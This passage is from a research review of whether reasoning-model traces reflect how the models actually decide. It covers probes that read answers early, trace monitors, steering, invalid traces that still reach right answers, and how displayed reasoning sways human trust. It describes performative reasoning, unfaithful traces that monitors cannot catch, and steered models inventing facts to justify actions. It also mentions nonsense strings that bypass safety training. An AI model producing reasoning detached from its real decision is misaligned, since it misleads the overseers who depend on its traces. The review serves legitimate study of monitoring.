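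The attention probe learns which positions in the trace to use and combines their vectors. On four-option MMLU exam questions, it averaged 88.0% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1. A probe that read one position at a time averaged only 31.9%, so a single vector in a long trace evidently doesn't reliably carry the answer. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, so the successful probe was probably not solving the questions itself.

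If the probe can predict the answer well before the monitor can, the text has fallen behind the internal state. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace:

$$\text{gap}=\lvert\Delta_{\text{probe}}-\Delta_{\text{monitor}}\rvert$$

Here Δ is the slope of the accuracy curve, and the researchers averaged the gap between the monitor's slope and the probe's over the whole trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 while the monitor's rises from 0.15 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, so the gap is 0.70. The gap is large because the probe was already accurate at the start, whereas the monitor had to read most of the trace to catch up.

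The table gives the gaps for MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

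For DeepSeek-R1, the gap almost vanished on the harder questions. The probe and the monitor both improved gradually over the trace, as one would expect if the model was working out the answer while writing. For GPT-OSS, the gap fell by only about half, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it.

A gap near zero shows only that the two methods improved at the same rate. If the probe rose from 0.45 to 0.95 and the monitor from 0.25 to 0.75, the gap would be zero, although the probe was always 20 points ahead. The size of the gap also depends on how cautious the monitor is. It was instructed not to solve the question and to answer that it couldn't tell unless the text clearly favored an option. A trace that reviews all four options before choosing one will therefore look uninformative for a long time, even if the review is honest.

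DeepSeek-R1's response to a question about the meaning of "New World Order" is an example of performative reasoning. The probe predicted the model's answer with more than 90% confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same.

Questions that are easy for a large model can be hard for a small one. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, whereas in the full model it was accurate almost from the start. The early gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the smaller models.

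An early answer isn't necessarily a fault. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's decision to refuse or comply with a request was often readable early. It points out that some prompts are clear enough for a model to make the right decision at once. To a reader, however, the trace of such a decision can look like the working for a difficult one.

### Visible changes of mind

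Traces often contain remarks such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". A reader could learn very little from them if models wrote them just as often when their internal confidence never changed. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step in which a model backtracked, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then separated the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, which made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces.

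Visible changes of mind occurred at 2.0% of the steps in these confident traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. These changes therefore tend to accompany real shifts in internal confidence, but a difference of about two to one is too small to support Boppana and colleagues' summary that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts.

In one trace, the remark and the shift in confidence came at the same step. The question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, and the probe at first assigned 90% confidence to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model's text noted the difference between the versions, and both the reasoning and the probe's reading changed. Across all the traces, however, the timing followed no consistent pattern. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the model was about twice as likely to reconsider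 in the ten steps after a shift in confidence as in stretches without one. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed considerably when the researchers used a window longer or shorter than ten steps.

Some of the checks visible in a trace have almost no effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a Nemotron3-Nano trace in which altering a verification step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. Scalena and colleagues also found that sentences questioning or rechecking the answer were common after the answer had stopped changing. A remark like "Wait" is some evidence that the model's answer was uncertain at some stage, but doesn't show that it was uncertain at that moment.

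### Whether an early answer is only a guess

An answer that a researcher can read early might be a provisional guess that the model would drop if its reasoning led elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often early answers last by forcing four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B to answer before the trace and again after every sentence of it. When the models had to choose a software tool for a request, the forced answer stayed the same throughout in 87% to 99% of cases. The figure was 50% to 68% for multiple-choice questions and only 8% to 31% for mathematics problems with numerical answers.

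On the mathematics problems, the forced answer changed between 7 and 14 times per trace on average, and many of the changes were reversed within three sentences. An answer read from the first few lines of such a trace would usually be a temporary guess. Forcing an answer contributes to this, because a model that has to answer at once will produce an answer even if it hasn't settled on one.

A model can also be confident in a guess it later abandons. Scalena and colleagues found that in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics, such guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Different traces for the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong answers. The researchers used only questions on which reasoning made a clear difference, excluding those the model could already answer correctly without it. Their finding that answers typically settle near the middle of the trace is therefore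 not evidence of how often an answer is settled before the trace begins.

Scalena and colleagues found that when the answer settled depended more on the model family than on the task. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues instead emphasize the difficulty of the task. The two studies selected different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

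Early information about the outcome need not include an answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would get a mathematics problem right, and its AUC was 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. When he separated easy problems from hard ones, the AUC fell to 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones. The probe evidently relied partly on difficulty, since the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that, on tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, the exact answer became readable only one step before the end of the reasoning, and earlier states held at most a rough indication of it.

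A probe could also be reading the candidate the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial logic problems with several possible answers. They took Qwen3.5-4B's vector just before it first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. From these vectors, one probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. Another probe, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

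Han and colleagues then replaced that vector with one from just before the model named a different candidate. The model named that other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. So a probe can read a candidate accurately, and changing the vector can change which candidate comes next, but neither result is much evidence about the final decision.

This objection doesn't hold everywhere. On MMLU, with Qwen3-8B's thinking turned on, Han and colleagues' probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23.0. The first probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was not just reading the correct answer.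 The MMLU test differed from the logic problems in the model, the task and the type of probe. An attempt to find out which of these differences mattered failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU are therefore probably more than the next option to appear in the text. They also usually last, since the probe predicted the final answer accurately. But the model may still be able to change them. If most of DeepSeek-R1's checks on easy questions confirm its first answer, that answer will predict the final one very well, even if a failed check would have changed it.

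### Steering reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated their probe and steering experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other tasks it was considerably lower than in the models without reasoning training. Steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model's answer depend more on what the model writes.

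Steering can fail for other reasons. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used probes to read the digits that Olmo-3-7B carries from one column to the next when adding numbers. Activation patching from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. The model may not have been using the information that the probes read, or the patches may have missed other places where it was stored.

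GPT-OSS-20B may also be an unusual case. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of their own steering experiments because its architecture, which sends each token through only some of the network's components, needs a different technique. They steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before either model wrote any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of requests. At the highest strengths, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. Vectors of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

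Steering can therefore work on reasoning models, at least for a choice that the forced-answer tests suggest is often settled early. Their traces also showed the faults that Cox and colleagues had described. When a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B correctly replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the user might want the song, reasoned that the volume tool must be the way to play it, and set the volume to 100. On one set of requests, two language models used as judges agreed on how to classify 58 decisions that steering had changed from no tool to a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

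The trace may still have contributed to these reversals. The strongest steering reversed 26% to 62% of decisions with Qwen3-4B's thinking on, but 18% to 29% with it off. If the decision had been completely fixed beforehand, the written reasoning should have made little difference to how easily steering could reverse it. But steering acted on every token the model wrote, so a long trace also gave it many more chances to take effect.

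## Whether a trace must be valid to be useful

A reader can check the reasoning in a trace whether or not the model's answer depended on it. A trace is valid if it gets from the question to the answer in correct steps. A natural assumption is that only valid or nearly valid traces help a model. Testing this requires a reliable way to tell valid traces from invalid ones, which rarely exists for ordinary language.

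Trace A in the train example ends with 7 − 3 = 4. A program can confirm the subtraction, but not that subtracting is the right way to answer the question. That depends on assumptions the trace leaves out, such as that the train arrives on the day it left and in the same time zone. Trace B contains no calculation, so a program that checked only arithmetic would find nothing wrong with it.

One way round this is to translate each step into formal logic. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system that does so while the model is still writing. The system adds unstated knowledge that the step relies on, such as "a father is a parent", and a logic solver then tests whether the conclusion follows. But the solver checks the translation, not the original sentence, so a mistranslation can make a valid step fail or an invalid one pass. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning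 via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) presents a related method that covers only first-order logic, and leaves general reasoning in ordinary language to future work. Researchers can also judge the steps against a rubric, though Nwadike and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence than a mechanical check.

### Word problems that a program can check

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoided translation by starting from the logic. Their benchmark, iGSM, imitates the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Like GSM-DC, it builds each problem from a graph of calculations, so a program can check a model's solution step by step. The program also writes its own solution, with only the steps the question needs.

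*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) explains the checks using a problem about manatees with arbitrary numbers. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

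iGSM keeps numbers small by doing all its arithmetic modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Step | Quantity | Calculation | Modulo 23 |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Ilea per manatee (*w*) | given | 18 |
| 2 | Manatees per salt marsh (*A*) | 3 + *w* = 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| 3 | Salivary glands per manatee (*Q*) | *A* = 21 | 21 |
| 4 | Organs per manatee (*m*) | *Q* + *w* = 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
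| 5 | Organs per salt marsh (*z*) | *A* × *m* = 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The problem doesn't include a method for getting the last two quantities. The solver has to recognise that ilea and salivary glands are both organs, add them, and multiply the total by the number of manatees, ignoring the walruses.

A program applies four checks to a model's trace. Earlier steps must define every quantity that a step uses. Each step must use exactly the quantities it depends on in the problem. The arithmetic must be right modulo 23, and the trace must end with the quantity the question asks for. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 in step 5 would fail the arithmetic check. Using *A* + *w* instead of *Q* + *w* in step 4 would fail the dependency check, even though *A* and *Q* are both 21 and the answer would still be 14.

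The program doesn't check which operation combines two quantities. A model that multiplied in step 4 instead of adding would get 21 × 18 = 378, which is 10 modulo 23, and then 21 × 10 = 210, which is 3 modulo 23. The trace would pass all four checks but end in a wrong answer. A "valid" trace in these experiments can therefore contain a mistake in reasoning.

### Right answers after invalid steps

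Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The training problems took at most 15 operations to solve, and every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths, some longer than any in training. The last column of the table shows how many of the invalid traces had faults that could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

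| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Fault visible only by comparison |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On problems with 15 operations, a correct answer almost always came with a valid trace, but on the hardest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. Just under half of those invalid traces had a fault that was visible in the trace itself, usually text that the program couldn't parse. The others passed every syntactic and arithmetic check, and nearly all of these failed because a step used the wrong quantity. Someone reading such a trace without the problem would have seen a series of correct calculations.

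A trace with a wrong step can still end in the right answer if the mistake doesn't affect it. Of the 384 traces at 23 operations whose faults were visible only by comparison, 234 used a wrong quantity without changing the step's result, as when *A* replaces *Q*. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. Mistakes are more likely to leave the answer unchanged in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and zeros are common. With more varied numbers, more of these mistakes would have produced wrong answers, so the 31.6% figure may not apply to other kinds of problems.

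The figure also depends on the model. Ye and colleagues reported that their model gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the problems with 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe but reached only 39.7%. At most 23.2% of the correct answers from Ye and colleagues' model could have had invalid traces, and only if it had answered all the remaining problems correctly.

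Validity was still a good sign that an answer was right. On the problems with 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones.

### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on damaged traces to test whether a model needs valid ones to learn from. For *swapped* training, they paired each problem and its correct answer with the trace from an unrelated problem. For *shuffled* training, they randomly reordered the tokens in only the first part of each trace. They also trained a model to answer without any trace. The table gives the accuracy of each model's answers.

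| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% of sentences shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
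| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of the models trained on damaged traces ever wrote a valid trace. The swapped model still answered 81.7% of problems correctly within the range of its training, but this average is high mainly because many of the problems were short. Nearly half took four operations or fewer, and the model got almost all of those right. At 15 operations it scored 19.9%, not far above the score of about 15% that a program would get by always answering zero.

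The swapped model wrote almost the same trace, about canned peas and canned broth, for a problem about sharks and another about newts, yet it answered both correctly (11 and 7). Since the traces contained nothing about either problem, the model must have worked out the answers from the prompt. It also did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace. Swapped training therefore shows that a model can solve easy problems despite an irrelevant trace, but it gives no evidence that the trace helped.

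Shuffling gives better evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences scrambled 21% of the tokens, because the researchers shuffled whole sentences, but accuracy was about the same as with valid traces, even on the longest problems. With 30% shuffled, the model still got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, three times as many as the model without traces.

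But the scrambled text still contained names and values that later steps could use. In one trace from the 30% model, the readable steps took two correct values, 13 and 22, from the scrambled part. In another, the model used 5 where the problem required 19, and the mistake carried through to the answer. Text that a reader can't follow may still hold results that the model needs. The model became less accurate as the researchers scrambled more of the trace, so the content evidently mattered.

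### Steps the question didn't need

Ye and colleagues' models almost never calculated a quantity that the question didn't need. The researchers took this as a sign that the models plan before writing. Probes of the models' internal states before the solution began supported this idea. They identified which quantities the answer required with at least 94.7% accuracy on ordinary test problems.

However, the training solutions also contained no unnecessary steps, so the models might have been reproducing that pattern. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, 40.2% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. But 37.8% of those problems had nothing unnecessary to calculate, so the model left out very little.

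In training, the question also always asks for a quantity at the end of the chain, which nothing else depends on. In the manatee problem, this is the number of organs per salt marsh. A model that simply works towards the end of the chain will therefore seem to choose the steps needed to answer the question. To tell these two behaviours apart, Puduppully and colleagues left the text of each problem unchanged but asked about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done before them.

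Suppose the new question asks only for the number of salivary glands per manatee. The model could stop at step 3. It might go on to calculate the organs, but it would almost never calculate the walruses. The model had not seen the original question, so it was following the steps that questions in its training had always required.

On correctly answered problems with 20 operations, re-asking raised the share of traces with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were needed for the original question, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary ones available. These extra steps can be correct, so a trace that includes them can pass every check. They appear because of the form of the training problems, rather than anything in the question.

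Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the absence of unnecessary steps comes from how the questions are posed. This seems too strong, because more than 90% of the correctly answered re-asked problems had traces with no unnecessary steps, which a model that always worked to the end of the chain could not have produced.

Ye and colleagues had seen similar extra steps. In most cases, the probe had wrongly marked the extra quantity as necessary before the model began its solution, so the steps reflected something about the model's internal state even though they may have been unnecessary.

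### Swapped traces in mazes

Swapped traces had a very different effect in mazes. The experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, in which models trained on search records from the wrong mazes still found correct paths, come from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training traces recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the square with the lowest score:

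$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start to square *n*, and *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance from *n* to the goal. A square that is five moves from the start and three columns and four rows from the goal scores 5 + 7 = 12. The trace records each square that the algorithm adds to its list and each one it finishes with. A program can replay these records and reject a trace that, for example, enters a wall or finishes with a square that was never on the list.

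As in iGSM, correct answers became less likely to have valid traces as the problems got harder. For a model trained on 50,000 mazes, 87.9% of correct paths had valid traces on searches of familiar length, but only 51.8% did on the longest searches. The share of mazes it solved also fell, from 67.8% to 16.2%.

The table compares models trained with no traces, correct traces and swapped traces. It also includes Qwen3-8B, a much larger general-purpose model, which the researchers fine-tuned on mazes with the search records written in English.

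| Model and test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model, same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small model, open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

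Small models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and far better than those trained without traces. When trained on a different type of maze, the models given swapped traces solved 89.1% of new mazes of that type, compared with 56.2% for those given correct traces.

For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, swapped traces did no better than no traces on any of the three types in the table, and correct traces raised accuracy on mazes with long corridors by about 21 percentage points. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those for the small models, because training on swapped traces greatly improved the original Qwen3-8B. But training on answers alone improved it at least as much. They also note that Qwen3-8B may already have learned to solve mazes before these experiments.

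They also trained small models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy was highest when the traces were all correct or all swapped. It was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. They conclude that accuracy depends on whether the training traces are consistent, not on whether they are correct. This is plausible, since a model trained on a mixture can't determine from the maze which kind of trace should follow.

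Consistency alone doesn't explain why an irrelevant trace would be better than none. A long trace may help by giving the model more forward passes, which can use the maze in the prompt whatever the trace contains. Or training on search records may teach the model something general about mazes. Comparing a model trained on swapped traces with one trained without traces can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in both their training data and what they write before answering.

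Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces failed in iGSM because harder problems need more calculations in sequence, each using the result of the last, whereas a new type of maze changes the layout within a grid of the same size. They also cite Pfau and colleagues, who found that meaningless filler tokens nearly matched a real chain of thought on a task that a model could do in parallel. Filler did not seem to replace reasoning that has to proceed step by step.

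Reinforcement learning can also improve answers without improving traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further with a reward based only on whether the path was correct. For the model trained on correct traces of the second maze type, accuracy on that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths that came with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on the first type, that share stayed at about 98%. Rewarding correct answers does not directly favor valid traces, though it does not always make traces less valid.

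### The case against treating traces as thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues use these results to argue that researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "thinking" or "reasoning". Developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1 rewarded correct answers without checking the steps, so that training did not require the steps to make sense. Models may write phrases such as "wait a minute" only because those phrases are common in the human writing they learn from. A reader may assume that the phrases mean what they would mean from a person, and a trace that runs for pages is almost impossible to verify.

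They make the same argument about length, which people often take as a measure of effort. Valmeekam and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between trace length and search difficulty on familiar mazes, but only 0.02 on an unfamiliar type. A model trained on complicated mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

Instead, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the text before an answer as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it helps:

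$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{task}+\text{addition})>P(\text{correct}\mid \text{task})$$

The added text doesn't have to be readable to satisfy this inequality. They point out that strings of apparent nonsense can get a model to ignore its safety training. But a sound derivation would satisfy the inequality too, so describing a trace this way doesn't show whether its meaning contributes to the answer.

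Their position is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that a trace can be meaningful to people, but argue that this may be a by-product of the training data and that users can't rely on it. They also exclude instructions a model sends to other software, because these have to make sense outside the model. When correctness matters, they recommend checking the answer itself.

Some evidence in earlier sections is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trace's meaning is only a by-product. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching experiment, for example, showed that Qwen3-4B usually used the intermediate results in its traces. In the iGSM results, the model trained on swapped traces failed on the longer problems, which suggests that a trace's content matters when a problem is too hard to solve without written steps.

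It is also unclear how far either set of experiments applies to current reasoning models. Most of the models were small and trained on artificial traces in a fixed format. A large model trained on a lot of human reasoning may use its traces differently, as the results for Qwen3-8B suggest. However, Kambhampati and colleagues cite question-answering experiments with pretrained Llama and Qwen models, in which training on incorrect traces gave better answers than training on correct ones. Puduppully and colleagues say their results can't be extended directly to the most advanced systems, which would need separate tests.

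An invalid trace also doesn't show that no reasoning took place. The checks reject a whole trace for a single fault, and small chances of error add up over many steps, so nearly all the steps in an invalid trace may be sound. A model may also have used the right quantity internally but written the wrong name, and the checks couldn't detect that the quantity was right.

Nwadike and colleagues argue instead that researchers should respond to flawed traces by measuring validity and faithfulness and training models to improve both, because a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model used a sound method or a shortcut. Even when the answer is right, a wrong step can cause trouble if someone uses the trace to teach a student or find a bug.

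## How seeing the reasoning changes people's trust

Checking a trace takes effort, and a reader may accept an answer just because reasoning came with it. Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure *trust*, which is an attitude towards a system. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as adopting the system's answer. A person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

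How often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One person accepts the 80 correct answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 60 of the correct answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the AI 80% of the time, but the first gets all 100 questions right and the second gets only 60.

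Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Most asked people to decide once on their own and again after seeing the AI's advice, which makes it possible to calculate two rates:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

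In the train example, a reader might work out that the trip takes 4 hours and then see trace B. Keeping the answer of 4 would raise the reader's relative self-reliance, and switching to 5 would lower it.

### A hiring experiment

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how displayed reasoning affects people who know something the AI doesn't. In a preregistered online experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the correct decisions came from a formula that weighted these ratings by 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten past decisions to learn from.

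For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, as the AI did. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. The weights made the AI more accurate than people without this rating and less accurate than people with it.

Participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, only the message "AI is thinking". A second group saw extensive reasoning, with three arguments that all reached the same recommendation. A third saw a brief version with only the first argument.

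| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from personality fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups agreed with the AI less often and made more accurate decisions once they had the extra rating. But agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group that saw no reasoning and by only about 9 points in the other two, which also gained less accuracy.

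Trusting the AI more can be justified. In the first phase, the AI was the better judge, and Chen and colleagues report that showing its reasoning brought modest gains in accuracy. In the second phase, participants had the most heavily weighted rating and knew that the AI lacked it. The displayed reasoning contained nothing about that rating, so it gave them no new reason to think the AI had judged a candidate's personality correctly. It could still have shown them which recommendations were close calls, where personality fit should decide. If they had used it this way, they would have gained more from the extra rating, not less. Their trust instead rose without becoming better matched to when the AI was right, which is a failure of calibration.

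The accuracy gain is the difference in accuracy between two phases, so it could have shrunk partly because reasoning improved accuracy in the first phase. That probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the AI by 2.0 points in the first phase but reduced the gain by 3.2 points. With only two options, first-phase accuracy can't have risen by more than agreement did unless reasoning also led people to reject more of the AI's mistakes. If it didn't, at least 1.2 points of the reduction came from worse decisions in the second phase.

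The participants also weren't professional recruiters, and they couldn't question the AI. Chen and colleagues note that experts might rely more on their own knowledge, or might be more easily persuaded by reasoning in their field's jargon.

### Why longer reasoning persuaded no better

Agreement was about the same with brief and extensive reasoning. This surprised Chen and colleagues, because research on persuasion generally finds that more elaborate arguments are more convincing. They didn't test the cause, but they describe displayed reasoning as a heuristic, which would mean that people take its presence as a sign of a sound recommendation and learn little more from its length. The study's design may also offer a simpler explanation, since the second and third arguments always supported the same recommendation as the first and so gave readers little new to consider.

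*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), an experiment with 213 participants, gives some support to the idea that the presence of an explanation matters most. Participants trusted a system more when it gave explanations, and whether these were pictures, rules or ordinary language made no significant difference. However, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. That experiment measured confidence rather than agreement, and a person can become more confident in an answer they would have accepted anyway.

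### Errors and confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice bad reasoning, which the hiring experiment did not do. They put errors into reasoning about 400 moral situations, each described in a picture and a short text. Some traces left out an important premise or step, some contradicted themselves, some invented a detail, and others had no error. The researchers also varied the tone, using words like "perhaps" to sound hedged and "definitely" to sound confident.

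Each of 800 participants saw one trace and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
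| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions, and these errors clearly lowered their trust. Omissions were much harder to spot. Even in sound traces, 15.5% of participants reported errors, and omissions raised that rate by only about 24 points. Omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered traces from six models. Trace B similarly leaves out the colleague, and a reader has to notice that something is missing.

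When participants missed an error, their agreement averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, close to the ratings for sound traces. When they reported the error, agreement averaged 3.30 and trust 1.99. Park and colleagues did not control who noticed an error, so the direction of the effect is unclear. Finding a flaw may have lowered people's agreement, or people who already agreed with the verdict may have read less critically. Average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even when the reasoning was sound, so "blind trust", the paper's term for the danger, doesn't describe the average participant.

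Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. This effect was largest for omissions. Confident wording had no significant effect on agreement or trust. The three reporting rates seem to include traces without errors, because they average 46%, while the average for flawed traces alone is 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, including errors that weren't there.

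### What copying might add

Neither experiment tested the effect of repeating the prompt. A trace that restates the reader's own facts may seem specific to the reader's case, and therefore more plausible, whether or not the model used those facts. This is a hypothesis. The closest experiments all changed something else at the same time.

The idea that an empty reason can persuade people comes from a psychology experiment described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). At a library copying machine, a researcher asked to go first in the queue to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. Agreement rose to 94% with "because I'm in a rush" and to 93% with "because I have to make copies", although the second reason only repeats what the request implies.

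Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw empty explanations and four of the ten who saw real ones. Those who chose salad set aside something they knew, much as some participants did in the hiring experiment. With groups this small, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time even if empty explanations had no effect. One of the empty explanations also had some content, a promise of the best result to people who followed the recommendation.

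In *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues asked 234 people to describe a personal problem to a chatbot, which showed some of them a short "thinking" message before replying. For example, when a user felt guilty about not spending enough time with their parents, the message mentioned guilt and balancing relationships, and promised evidence-based guidance. Messages that emphasized expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Messages that emphasized emotional support also referred to the user's problem, but their rating of 65.4 was not significantly higher than with no message. This suggests that claiming expertise mattered more than repeating the user's problem.

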